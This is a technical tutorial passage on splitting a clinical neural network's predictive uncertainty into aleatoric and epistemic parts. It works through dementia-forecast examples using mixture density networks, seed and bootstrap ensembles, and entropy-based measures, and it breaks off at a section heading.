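# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in clinical neural networks, and testing the estimates on new cohorts

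## The two kinds of uncertainty and the problem of a new cohort

A neural network's forecast of a patient's illness can be uncertain for two reasons. The illness may be unpredictable, so that patients with the same measurements have different outcomes. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the spread in outcomes that remains no matter how many such patients the training data contain. The network may also have had too few such patients to learn from. This causes epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right prediction that comes from what the model has not learned. The values that a method computes for the two are called the aleatoric estimate and the epistemic estimate, and either can be wrong.

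Engineers and probability theorists drew this distinction well before machine learning researchers did. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) made it popular in deep learning with experiments on photographs, and *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveyed the methods based on it. Researchers still dispute the definitions, but the ones above are close to common usage and are enough to start with.

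### One forecast, two reasons for its width

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has mild cognitive impairment (MCI), meaning that tests show a decline in her memory or thinking but she still manages everyday life. A network receives her test scores, brain-scan measurements and past diagnoses, and forecasts her score five years ahead on the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, a clinician's rating of six areas of functioning that runs from 0 (no impairment) to 18. The forecast is 5, give or take 4. A score of 1 would mean she had hardly changed, while a score of 9 would mean she very probably had dementia.

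That width may come from the disease itself. In the unreviewed preprint *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning*, Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026) note that some MCI patients stay stable for years while others progress rapidly, and that the same history can be compatible with both. If the training data include several hundred women much like her, half of whom declined, a wide forecast is correct, and data from another thousand such women would not narrow it.

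Now take a man whose symptoms began at 52 and whose forecast is equally wide. The training data hold four patients as young as he is. Perhaps the illness runs a fairly regular course at his age, but nobody could tell from four people, and networks that learned from slightly different samples of patients would give him quite different forecasts. Another thousand patients of his age would help a great deal. (They might also reveal that young patients vary as much as old ones. The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together.)

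Aleatoric uncertainty is usually called "irreducible" because data from more patients cannot reduce it, but a new measurement can. A network that receives only cognitive test scores cannot distinguish two patients with the same scores whose hippocampus, a brain structure central to memory, is shrinking at different rates. Adding hippocampal volume from an MRI scan makes some of the difference between their outcomes predictable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show geometrically that two groups that overlap along one axis can separate completely when a second axis is added. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises as aleatoric uncertainty falls. Both quantities therefore depend on the choice of measurements and model, and it makes little sense to ask how much aleatoric uncertainty MCI has without specifying what the clinic measured.

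### How a network predicts a distribution

An ordinary regression network outputs one number per patient. To express a spread it can output two: the mean μ and the variance σ² of a bell curve. Training then needs a rule that rewards good curves, and the usual rule is likelihood, the height of the predicted curve at the outcome that actually occurred. Training adjusts the network's weights until the observed outcomes are as likely as possible under its predictions. In practice the software minimises the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which for a bell curve and an observed outcome y is, apart from a constant,

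loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A larger variance shrinks the loss's penalty for a miss but raises its logarithm term. Suppose the predicted mean misses the outcome by 2 points. The loss is 2.00 with σ² = 1, 1.19 with σ² = 4, and 1.51 with σ² = 16. It is lowest when the variance equals the squared miss, which here is 4. One patient's miss cannot be predicted in advance, so the best available variance for many similar patients is their average squared miss, which is the spread of their outcomes around the prediction. As Kendall and Gal stress, the network can therefore learn a variance without being given a "true" uncertainty for any patient.

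Likelihood is one of the proper scoring rules, which are training rules whose expected loss is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) recommended them for training networks generally. The same rules can train a network to output several bell curves at once, which would suit the woman of 74 better than a single curve if her likely outcomes form two clusters.

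A single network trained in this way learns the spread among its training patients. Kendall and Gal state that this spread does not capture epistemic uncertainty. For the man of 52, the network still outputs a mean and a variance, but it extrapolates both, mostly from people twenty years older. Almost no patients like him contributed to the loss, so training did little to penalise a curve that is too narrow or in the wrong place.

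### The law of total variance

To estimate the missing part one needs more than one model. These may be several networks trained for the same task, or draws from a probability distribution over a network's weights. Write θ for the model and Y for the patient's outcome. The law of total variance is then

Var(Y) = E_θ[Var(Y | θ)] + Var_θ(E[Y | θ])

or, in words, total variance = average of the models' variances + variance of the models' means. The proof is short. Under any one model, the expected square of the outcome equals that model's variance plus the square of its mean. Average this over the models and subtract the square of the overall mean. The average variance comes through untouched, and what remains is the average squared mean minus the squared average mean, which is the variance of the means.

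With invented figures for five networks, the two patients might look like this:

| Patient | Means of the five networks | Average of variances | Variance of means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 74 | 4.5, 5, 5, 5, 5.5 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Man of 52 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The pooled forecast has the same centre and variance for both. In the usual reading, the average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) sets out this reading for neural networks with random weights, and Hariharan and colleagues adopt it for Alzheimer's disease.

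The same arithmetic applies to a yes-or-no outcome such as conversion to dementia. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of entirely unknown bias. Both give a probability of one half for heads and, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, a total variance of 1/4. All of the fair coin's variance is aleatoric, while the unknown coin's variance, if every bias is equally plausible, is 1/6 aleatoric and 1/12 epistemic. A predicted 50 per cent risk of dementia can likewise be based on strong evidence or on very little.

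The equation is a theorem that holds for any collection of models, but calling its terms aleatoric and epistemic assumes that the collection represents what is not known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about which model of a given type is best and doubt about whether that type of model is right at all. More data will settle the first kind of doubt, but most methods ignore the second because it is so hard to quantify. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think it is reasonable to ignore it for neural networks because these are flexible enough to fit almost any relationship.

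Agreement among networks is reassuring only if networks with too little data would have disagreed. *Position* (2025) finds that regularisation, the set of techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, can bias the epistemic estimate even when the network is able to represent the true relationship. It also finds that each existing method captures only some of the contributions to the variance. In the clinical example, regularisation might pull all five networks towards the typical older patient. The man of 52 would then receive five similar forecasts, all of them wrong, and an epistemic estimate near zero.

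### Why the split matters in a clinic

The source of a forecast's uncertainty matters when the decision can wait or someone can get more information, because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different information. Enlarging the training set would not help the woman of 74. A further test might narrow her forecast, and more frequent visits would at least catch a decline early. For the man of 52, the remedy is to add younger patients to the training data and, until then, to have a specialist look at his case. If a doctor has to act on a forecast immediately, the source of its uncertainty may not matter much, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesian statisticians often argue this way.

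de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, describe the same choice for heart recordings. If the uncertainty about an electrocardiogram is aleatoric, a second doctor who reads the same trace should in theory do no better, and the patient needs another recording or a different test. If it is epistemic, a second reading can help. But they go on to warn that current methods do not reliably separate the two kinds in classification, where the network chooses among categories, and they judge it infeasible for now to attach different actions to the two estimates. A dementia score is a number and not a category, so the warning does not transfer automatically. It does mean that anyone who proposes such actions first has to show that the two estimates measure different things.

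### What changes in a new cohort

Patients like the 52-year-old man were rare in the training data. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a hospital applies the network to an external cohort, meaning patients from another study or hospital whose data were not used in training. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways such a cohort can differ from the training data and give clinical causes for each.

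In covariate shift, the mix of patients and their measurements changes, but the relationship between measurements and outcome stays the same. This happens when a surgical centre accepts older patients with more tumours, provided that a patient with given measurements has the same prognosis there as elsewhere. In concept shift, the relationship itself changes. Two centres may operate on patients with identical measurements but see different recurrence rates because one gives better care after surgery, or because an unrecorded genetic alteration is more common in one region.

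Clinicians call the proportions of diagnoses and severities in a cohort its case mix. A memory clinic might see mostly patients with dementia, while a volunteer study has mostly healthy people. This difference is a covariate shift if the network's inputs include diagnosis and severity. If severity is not measured, patients with the same inputs will have worse outcomes on average in the sicker cohort, and the difference is a concept shift.

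These differences affect forecasts. Bertsimas and colleagues studied six cohorts of patients from the United States, Europe and Japan who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They examined how calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, changed when models moved from one cohort to another. Calibration error grew with the statistical distance between the cohorts, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Because their distance combines measurements and outcomes, these correlations cannot show which type of shift increased the error.

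The type of shift matters a good deal for uncertainty estimates. Repeated tosses allow a good estimate of a coin's bias and of the remaining uncertainty about it, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that this estimate is of little use if someone may swap the coin. Concept shift is like such a swap, and it can happen even when the new patients' recorded data look entirely familiar.

### The claim to be tested

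A clinical service hopes to use these estimates to detect when a model makes more errors on a new cohort. The epistemic estimate should rise where errors rise, while the aleatoric estimate should stay about level if the noise in the outcome is unchanged. If the new hospital's staff rate dementia less consistently, however, outcomes there are noisier and the aleatoric estimate should be higher.

Kendall and Gal published an early form of this claim, concluding that epistemic uncertainty increases on data unlike the training data but aleatoric uncertainty does not. They trained a network to estimate depth in outdoor photographs. As they increased the training set from a quarter of the images to all of them, the average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 2.78 and the error also fell, while the aleatoric variance barely changed (0.506 to 0.485). When they tested the network trained on all the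 images on indoor photographs from an unrelated collection, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87, while the aleatoric variance stayed similar at 0.461.

Kendall and Gal's second experiment fits this less well. When a network that labelled objects in street scenes was given indoor photographs, its epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, but its aleatoric measure also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, call the general conclusion misleading, and add that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it. Kendall and Gal also reported no errors for the indoor photographs in either experiment, so their figures show that the epistemic estimate rose on unfamiliar images, but not whether it rose where the network was wrong. A test on patients has to record the errors in the new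 cohort alongside both estimates, preferably for each patient, because a cohort's average error and average uncertainty can both rise even when the uncertainty estimate is no higher for the patients whose forecasts are wrong.

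## Estimating variance from one network: the mixture density network

A single bell curve is a poor forecast for a patient whose illness could take either of two courses. A mixture density network, which Christopher Bishop introduced in 1994, outputs several bell curves and combines them into one distribution. The variance of that distribution has a short formula with two terms. Researchers agree on the formula, but some treat the second term as epistemic uncertainty and others treat it as aleatoric. This choice can change how most of a patient's uncertainty is labelled.

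### What the network outputs

Each bell curve in the mixture is a component. It has a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a weight π, which is the predicted probability that the patient's outcome comes from that component. The weights add up to 1. With K components, the predicted density of an outcome y is

p(y) = π₁ N(y; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π_K N(y; μ_K, σ_K²)

where N(y; μ, σ²) is the height of a bell curve at y. The network computes all of these numbers from the patient's measurements, but the designer has to choose K beforehand.

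Hariharan and colleagues use three components to forecast three quantities at each future visit: the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes, an orientation score from a short cognitive test, and hippocampal volume. Each component has one weight, plus a mean and standard deviation for each quantity, for a total of 21 numbers per visit. Because the three quantities share the weight, a component can describe a whole course of illness, such as a rising dementia score with a shrinking hippocampus.

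Training minimises −log p(y), averaged over the patients, as it does for a single curve. Each outcome mostly adjusts the components that gave it a high density, so the components come to specialise in different groups of outcomes. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, argue that mixtures need relatively little data because even one outcome from a rare course directly affects the weight of its component. They tested this on a simulated system with a hidden parameter. With 50 training examples, the mixture network's loss on new data was 85.6, against 691.2 for a more flexible model that builds its distribution by gradually transforming random noise. With 10,000 examples, the two did about equally well. Clinical cohorts are often closer to the small end of that range, but real patients may not fall into a few clearly separated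 groups as the simulated trajectories did.

### Numerical safeguards

The formula for the loss is simple, but computing it can easily fail. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained such networks to steer a simulated car and described several remedies in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*. To make the weights positive and add up to 1, the software exponentiates the network's raw outputs and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. Exponentiating large outputs would cause overflow, so Choi and colleagues first subtract the largest output from all of them, which leaves the weights unchanged.

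The opposite trouble arises when an outcome lies far from every component. Its density is then so small that the computer may round it to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Choi and colleagues add 10⁻⁶ to the density before taking the logarithm. This prevents the crash but has a cost for unusual patients. If the network currently predicts a single curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, an outcome of 2 has a density of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The added constant swamps it, and the correction that this patient should make to the network shrinks to about one three-thousandth of its proper size. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) avoids this by working with logarithms throughout. If a_k is the logarithm of component k's weighted height and a_max is the largest of them, then

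log p(y) = a_max + log Σ_k exp(a_k − a_max)

The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1, so the sum cannot vanish and the loss needs no added constant.

A third safeguard limits the widths of the curves. If a component's centre lands exactly on one patient's outcome, the likelihood grows without bound as the curve narrows. A dementia rating is prone to this problem because many healthy people score exactly 0. Hariharan and colleagues keep every standard deviation between 0.0001 and 10. Choi and colleagues instead use a function that keeps every variance below 5.

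### The variance of the mixture

Write m for the mean of the whole mixture, which is the weighted average of the components' means. The proof of the law of total variance in the first section works for components as well as for models, provided that each component counts in proportion to its weight. It gives

Var(Y) = Σ_k π_k σ_k² + Σ_k π_k (μ_k − m)²

The first sum is the within-component variance, the average width of the curves. The second is the between-component variance, the spread of their centres.

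For example, a mixture for the one-year change in a dementia score might have two components. One has weight 0.7, mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and describes patients who stay about the same. The other has weight 0.3, mean 2 and standard deviation 0.8, and describes patients who decline. The mixture mean is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the variance is calculated as follows.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
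|---|---|---|
| Within-component | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.8² | 0.255 |
| Between-component | 0.7 × (0 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (2 − 0.6)² | 0.840 |
| Total | | 1.095 |

About 77 per cent of the variance lies between the components.

### Two readings of one formula

The formula has the same form as the earlier split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with components in place of models, and Choi and colleagues interpret its terms the same way. A network with a single bell curve learns its variance from the noise in the data, so they treat each component's variance as noise too and call the within-component term aleatoric. They also show that a prediction's expected squared error is the noise variance plus the expected squared distance between the learned function and the true one, which they call epistemic. Because the mixture's variance also has two terms, they match its second term with that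 distance.

The between-component term is a doubtful match for the distance in the error formula. That distance runs from the network's prediction to the truth, whereas the between-component term measures how far apart the network's own centres lie. A network can fit two well-separated groups of patients perfectly and still have a large between-component variance.

Hariharan and colleagues give the same formula but count all of the variance as aleatoric. For epistemic uncertainty, they use the disagreement among several networks. Casali, Brusaferri and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Uncertainty Quantification of Voxel-wise Supervised Models*, do the same when they estimate diffusion and blood flow in tissue from MRI signals. On simulated scans, their aleatoric estimate for the diffusion coefficient fell, as it should, from 4.5 to 1.6 per cent of the parameter's range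 as the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 25 to 100. *Quantifying Multimodality in World Models* (2021) also classes multiple peaks in an outcome's distribution as a special kind of aleatoric uncertainty. Others have followed Choi's reading, however. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, present it as the standard way to get both uncertainties from one mixture network.

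For the patients in the example, 77 per cent of the uncertainty is epistemic under the first reading and none is under the second. A clinic that followed the first reading would look for more training data.

### Three synthetic tests

Choi and colleagues tested their interpretation on artificial data, where they knew the source of the uncertainty. Their network had ten components and learned a wavy surface over a square. In the first test, they removed all the training points from a quarter of the square. In the second, they kept those points but added uniform random noise between −2 and +2 to their outcomes. In the third, which they called "composition of functions", the data came from both the surface and its mirror image, so every position had two correct outcomes.

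| Test | Within-component variance | Between-component variance |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of data | High | High |
| Heavy noise | High | High in places, low in others |
| Composition of functions | Low | High where the two surfaces are far apart |

The first row is the best evidence that the between-component term reflects epistemic uncertainty. Both terms rose where the data were missing, but the between-component term distinguished the empty region more clearly. Choi and colleagues also tested the method of Kendall and Gal, which runs one network 50 times with a random subset of its units switched off, and found that its estimates hardly changed in the empty region.

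The last row is evidence against the interpretation. Both outcomes occur at each position, and more data would only confirm this, so the spread between them is aleatoric by the usual definition. Choi and colleagues seem to accept this earlier in their paper, where they describe a driver who could reasonably pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and call this a case of high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. Yet the term they label epistemic in their formula includes the gap between two such choices.

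The two terms together also don't reliably identify the cause, although Choi and colleagues claim they do. The between-component term was high in parts of the noisy region, and there the two values look the same as they do where data are missing. Choi and colleagues attribute this mixed result to epistemic uncertainty that data can explain away even when the data are noisy. The shape of the noise may be a simpler explanation. Evenly spread noise has a flat-topped distribution, which several narrow curves side by side fit better than one bell curve. Fitting the noise this way moves some of it from the within-component term into the between-component term.

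Their driving experiment does not settle the matter either. They had the simulated car switch to a cautious, rule-based controller whenever the between-component variance passed a threshold, and collisions fell from 7.55 per cent of runs to none. But collisions also fell to none when the within-component variance was the trigger, although the car drove more cautiously and hardly ever changed lanes. In a second set of runs, in lighter traffic, there were again no collisions with the between-component trigger, and there were collisions in 1.16 per cent of runs with the within-component trigger. All the percentages in that set fit a total of 86 runs, so the difference was probably a single crash.

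### Two courses and unlimited data

A thought experiment distinguishes the readings more clearly. Suppose patients with a given set of measurements truly follow the two courses in the example, with 70 per cent staying stable and 30 per cent declining by about 2 points, and the network is trained on increasing numbers of them. With 20 such patients, the estimated share of decliners could easily be 20 or 40 per cent, which would put the between-component variance at 0.64 or 0.96 even if the network's estimates of both centres were exact. With 2,000 patients, the estimated share is typically within about a percentage point of the truth, and the variance is within 0.02 of 0.84, the value it would reach with unlimited data.

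The extra patients removed the epistemic uncertainty, which was the uncertainty about the figure of 0.84, but they did not reduce the figure itself. Only a new measurement that distinguished the two groups would do that, leaving a total variance of 0.09 for a stable patient and 0.64 for a decliner. A single network's output does not show how far 0.84 might be from the right value, since the network trained on 20 patients would present its estimate of 0.64 or 0.96 in the same way.

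Guilhoto and colleagues simulated a physical example of this case, in which a particle drifts towards one of three bodies chosen at random on each run. They trained a mixture network to predict the particle's path from its starting point. The network used one component for each body and gave the components weights that did not depend on the starting point. The spread between the components came from the random choice of body, which no number of simulated runs could make predictable.

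Giving the two terms separate meanings is also difficult because almost the same forecast can be split in quite different ways. A single bell curve with variance 1 has no between-component variance. Two equally weighted curves with variance 0.75 and centres at −0.5 and +0.5 also have a total variance of 1, but a quarter of it lies between the components. The two densities differ by less than 0.01 everywhere, so the likelihood loss is nearly the same for both, and the starting weights or the choice of K may determine which one the network learns. The total variance is much more stable than its parts, which is a good reason to keep the terms together, as Hariharan and colleagues do.

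### Why the spread can grow where data are missing

If the between-component variance is not epistemic uncertainty, its rise over the empty quarter of Choi's square needs another explanation. The likely reason is that the network computes each centre as a separate weighted sum of the same internal features. The loss fits these sums to real outcomes only where there are training patients, so the centres can move apart elsewhere, much as lines that agree over the data separate when extended. Components with almost no weight among the training patients may also gain weight elsewhere, even though training did little to make their centres accurate.

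The same freedom allows the spread to shrink far from the data, because nothing in the loss favours a wide forecast where there are no patients. One component's weight may approach 1 there. If the weights in the example became 0.99 and 0.01 with the centres still 2 points apart, the between-component variance would drop from 0.84 to 0.04, and the forecast would look more certain because the patient was unfamiliar. The signal also depends on training settings, so it needs checking each time someone trains a new network. Choi and colleagues found that the empty region showed up more clearly as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large network weights.

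A later study from an overlapping team shows how uneven the signal can be on real data. In *Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a ten-component network on ordinary driving and tested whether its variances were higher during abnormal driving. They used the AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal moment has a higher value than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. For cars that failed to keep their lane, the between-component variance scored 0.82 on straight roads and 0.84 at crossroads. For near-collisions and dangerous overtaking on straight roads, it scored 0.53 and 0.54. Giving the network five successive moments instead of one raised the score for overtaking to 0.78, but the score for near-collisions only to 0.65. The within-component variance scored 0.37 and 0.21 on the lane failures, so it was usually lower during the abnormal driving.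 A hospital could not assume from these results that an unfamiliar patient will have a wide forecast.

### What the analytic estimate offers, and what corrupts it

The main advantage of the mixture variance is speed. One forward pass, a single run of the patient's data through the network, gives every number in the formula. Choi and colleagues measured 48 milliseconds for their method and 1,209 for the one with 50 repeated forecasts, about 25 times as long. The formula also gives the exact variance, with no sampling error. By comparison, an estimate of a bell curve's variance from 200 random draws has a standard error of about 10 per cent.

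Hariharan and colleagues go further and call it an "analytically exact" estimator of the irreducible uncertainty. It is exact for the distribution that the network predicts, which may differ from the distribution of patients' outcomes. Arnez and colleagues rate mixture networks as badly calibrated unless corrected afterwards, and cite work on steering in which the networks were overconfident. Compared with a single bell curve, Casali and colleagues' mixture was better calibrated on two tissue properties and slightly overconfident on the third.

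An error in the predicted mean can inflate the predicted variance. If the network's mean is wrong by 1 point for every patient in some group, the loss is lowest when their predicted variance is 1 too high, so the variance attributed to the disease includes the network's own error. The variance also understates the expected squared error when the reported forecast is not the mixture mean. Choi and colleagues and Casali and colleagues both report the mean of the component with the largest weight. In the example this is 0, while the variance of 1.095 is measured from the mixture mean of 0.6. The expected squared error of the reported forecast is therefore 1.095 + 0.6² = 1.455, about a third more than the variance.

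With too few components, the network can get the mean and variance right but the shape of the distribution wrong. A single bell curve fitted to the two courses would have the correct mean of 0.6 and variance of 1.095. But it would peak at 0.6, where few patients end up, and its 90 per cent interval would run from −1.1 to 2.3, whereas the middle 90 per cent of patients lie between −0.4 and 2.8. Casali and colleagues tried 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 components and chose 10 by the loss on data held back from training. Even when there are enough components, training can put all the weight on one or a few of them, a failure known as mode collapse. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (2026) tested ordinary likelihood training on two artificial problems, each with two equally likely outcomes. On the easier one, the weights collapsed only at the highest learning rate,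 which sets how far each training step moves the network. On the harder one, training was unstable and collapse occurred across learning rates. Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, found that collapse persisted even with training techniques meant to prevent it.

Limits on the curves' widths can also distort the estimate. Under Choi's ceiling of 5, a component cannot represent noise with a variance of 9. The network can reach the right total variance only by moving its centres apart, which makes pure noise appear as between-component variance. A floor has the reverse effect when a component has collapsed onto a common score, because the floor sets how narrow that component becomes.

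The hardest case to detect is a patient far from the training data, such as the man of 52 in the first section. The network extrapolates his mixture weights, means and standard deviations. The formula combines them correctly, but the resulting variance may be far too small or too large, and it does not measure how much other networks would disagree about him.

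## Estimating disagreement between networks: seed and bootstrap ensembles

The direct way to estimate how much other networks would disagree about a patient is to train several and compute the variance of their mean forecasts. What this variance measures depends on how the networks, called ensemble members, differ. In a seed ensemble, which many authors call a deep ensemble, all members train on the same patients and differ only in the random choices made in training. In a bootstrap ensemble, each member also trains on a different random sample of the patients.

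### The two procedures

Training starts from random weights and works through the patients in small batches, in random order. A number called the seed determines the starting weights and the order, so two runs with different seeds end with different weights. The two networks usually fit the training patients about equally well, but their forecasts for other patients can differ.

Building and using a seed ensemble takes four steps:

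1. Choose the number of members, M. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* recommends five.
2. Train each member on all the patients, with its own seed.
3. For a new patient, record the mean and variance that each member predicts.
4. Average the variances to get the aleatoric estimate. Compute the variance of the means, known as the between-member variance, to get the epistemic estimate.

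The ensemble's forecast is the equally weighted average of its members' distributions. If each member is a mixture density network with three Gaussian components, a five-member ensemble's forecast is a mixture of fifteen Gaussians.

A bootstrap ensemble changes only the training step. For each member, the software builds a new training set by drawing n patients at random from the original n, returning each to the pool before the next draw. Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to estimate how much a statistic would vary if a study were repeated with new subjects. Researchers can't repeatedly recruit a new clinical cohort, so the method treats the existing cohort as the whole population and samples from it. Members normally have different seeds as well, so their disagreement reflects both the randomness of training and chance in which patients joined the study.

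The choice of sample matters for the man of 52 because the training data include only four patients his age. The number of such patients in a resample also averages four, with a standard deviation of about two, and roughly one resample in eleven contains one or none. For the woman of 74, who has perhaps 400 similar patients, the standard deviation is about 20, or only 5 per cent. The evidence about him therefore varies much more between bootstrap members than the evidence about her, whereas the members of a seed ensemble all learn from the same four patients his age.

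### Resampling when patients have several visits

When a cohort follows patients over time, each patient has several records, and the software must draw whole patients rather than single visits. If every patient has six visits and the software draws visits, the chance that a resample omits all six of a given patient's visits is about 0.25 per cent. Almost every member of the ensemble would then train on almost every patient, so the set of patients, which the bootstrap is meant to vary, would hardly differ between members.

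For a simple average, one can calculate the size of the error. If each patient has six visits and the scores at different visits have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the cohort's average score is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 times as large as it would be with independent visits. A bootstrap that draws single visits treats them as independent, so its estimate of the variance would be five times too small. There is no such formula for a neural network, but drawing single visits still underestimates the variance.

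Jain and Bates (2025) prove in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that a bootstrap ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty correctly in large samples. Their proof assumes that the training cases are independent draws, which is a reasonable approximation for patients but false for visits by the same patient. The theory therefore also requires drawing whole patients rather than individual visits. If patients from one clinic resemble each other and the service wants to know how the model might vary with the choice of clinics, the same argument favours drawing whole clinics.

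### Weighting patients instead of drawing them

When n draws are made with replacement from a cohort of n patients, the chance that they all miss a particular patient is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.37 for any cohort of reasonable size. Each member therefore trains without about 37 per cent of the patients, while some others appear more than once. The omitted patients can be used to test that member, but in a small cohort, training without more than a third of the patients is a serious drawback.

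Another method keeps all the patients and gives them random weights. The software draws a number for each patient from an exponential distribution with mean 1, divides it by the sum of all the patients' numbers, and multiplies that patient's part of the training loss by the result. All of a patient's visits receive the same weight. Together, the patients' weights follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution.

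Both schemes vary a patient's influence by about the same amount, since the standard deviation of the weight is close to its mean in each. Only the Dirichlet scheme gives every patient a nonzero weight, although about one in ten receives less than a tenth of the average weight. Jain and Bates chose Dirichlet weights for their experiments because they expected a network to fit the data better if no case was missing. Their proof covers both schemes, but they report no experiment that compares them.

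### From five forecasts to an epistemic fraction

Suppose five mixture networks forecast the one-year change in dementia score, as in the previous section's example. For one patient, their means are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and their variances again average 1.095. The squared distances from the overall mean of 0.6 are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, and sum to 0.10. Dividing by M − 1 = 4 gives a between-member variance of 0.025.

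The calculation for the table in the first section divides by 5, which treats the five networks as the complete collection. Here they are a sample of the many networks that training could have produced, and dividing by 4 corrects for measuring their spread around their own average. Software packages differ in which divisor they use, and with only five networks, dividing by 4 instead of 5 raises the epistemic estimate by a quarter.

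The epistemic fraction is the epistemic variance divided by the total predictive variance:

0.025 / (1.095 + 0.025) ≈ 0.022

So about 2 per cent of this patient's predicted variance comes from disagreement between the networks. Small fractions are common for patients who resemble the training data, but the figure also depends heavily on the method. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) compares a seed ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, the method Kendall and Gal used, which randomly switches off units. On diabetes data, both methods gave an average aleatoric estimate of 0.026. The average epistemic estimate was 0.027 with dropout, about half the total, but rounded to 0.000 with the seed ensemble. The two methods had similar prediction errors, and the seed ensemble's intervals were better calibrated. A clinic that relied on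 the dropout estimate to conclude that half of the uncertainty was epistemic would have planned a larger study without good reason.

### How many members are enough

A variance computed from five numbers is very imprecise. If the means of the M members are normally distributed with variance σ², then (M − 1) times the estimated variance, divided by σ², has a chi-square distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean M − 1 and variance 2(M − 1), so the relative standard error of the estimate is √(2 / (M − 1)). For five members this is √0.5, or about 71 per cent.

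In the example, a 95 per cent interval for the true between-member variance runs from 0.009 to 0.21, so the epistemic fraction could be anywhere from 0.8 to 16 per cent. If the estimates for two patients with the same true variance were independent, one would be at least twice the other about half the time. They usually aren't independent, because the same five networks produce the forecasts for every patient. If one network's forecasts are unusual for young patients, the epistemic estimate is inflated for all of them, and averaging over the group does not remove the error.

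Five networks is still a sensible ensemble size for forecasting. Averaging the forecasts of M networks reduces the variance due to training randomness to 1/M of its value for a single network, so the first few networks provide most of the reduction.

| Members | Relative standard error of the between-member variance | Training-randomness variance left in the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 20% |
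| 10 | 47% | 10% |
| 20 | 32% | 5% |
| 50 | 20% | 2% |

Increasing the ensemble from 5 to 50 members improves the forecast only slightly but makes the epistemic estimate much more precise. Reducing the estimate's relative standard error to 10 per cent would take about 200 members, which is impractical for most large networks. These figures assume that the members' forecasts are normally distributed. If training occasionally produces a network whose forecast is very different from the others, the estimate is even noisier.

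### Entropy for yes-or-no outcomes

When a network predicts categories, such as whether a patient will convert to dementia, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a set of predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_K is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero if one category has probability 1 and highest if all categories are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its maximum for two categories is 0.693.

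The ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its average prediction, and the aleatoric estimate is the average of the members' entropies. The difference between the two is the mutual information, which serves as the epistemic estimate. It measures how much, on average, learning which member was right would reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

Suppose five networks predict a patient's risk of conversion as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 0.693. The entropies of the five individual predictions average 0.513, which leaves a mutual information of 0.180, about a quarter of the total. If all five networks had predicted 0.5, the total would still be 0.693, but the mutual information would be zero.

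Mutual information is not simply variance on another scale. Jain and Bates show that for a yes-or-no outcome with true probability p, in a large sample, it is approximately

variance of the predicted probability / (2p(1 − p))

The same disagreement therefore produces higher mutual information when the predicted risk is near 0 or 1. If the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.02 around a risk of 0.5, the mutual information is about 0.0008. Around a risk of 0.05, it is about 0.0042, roughly five times as much. Ranking patients by mutual information instead of variance will therefore move some low-risk patients up the list. The formula also implies that, in large samples, doubling the number of training cases halves the epistemic uncertainty.

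### How much of the disagreement comes from the sample

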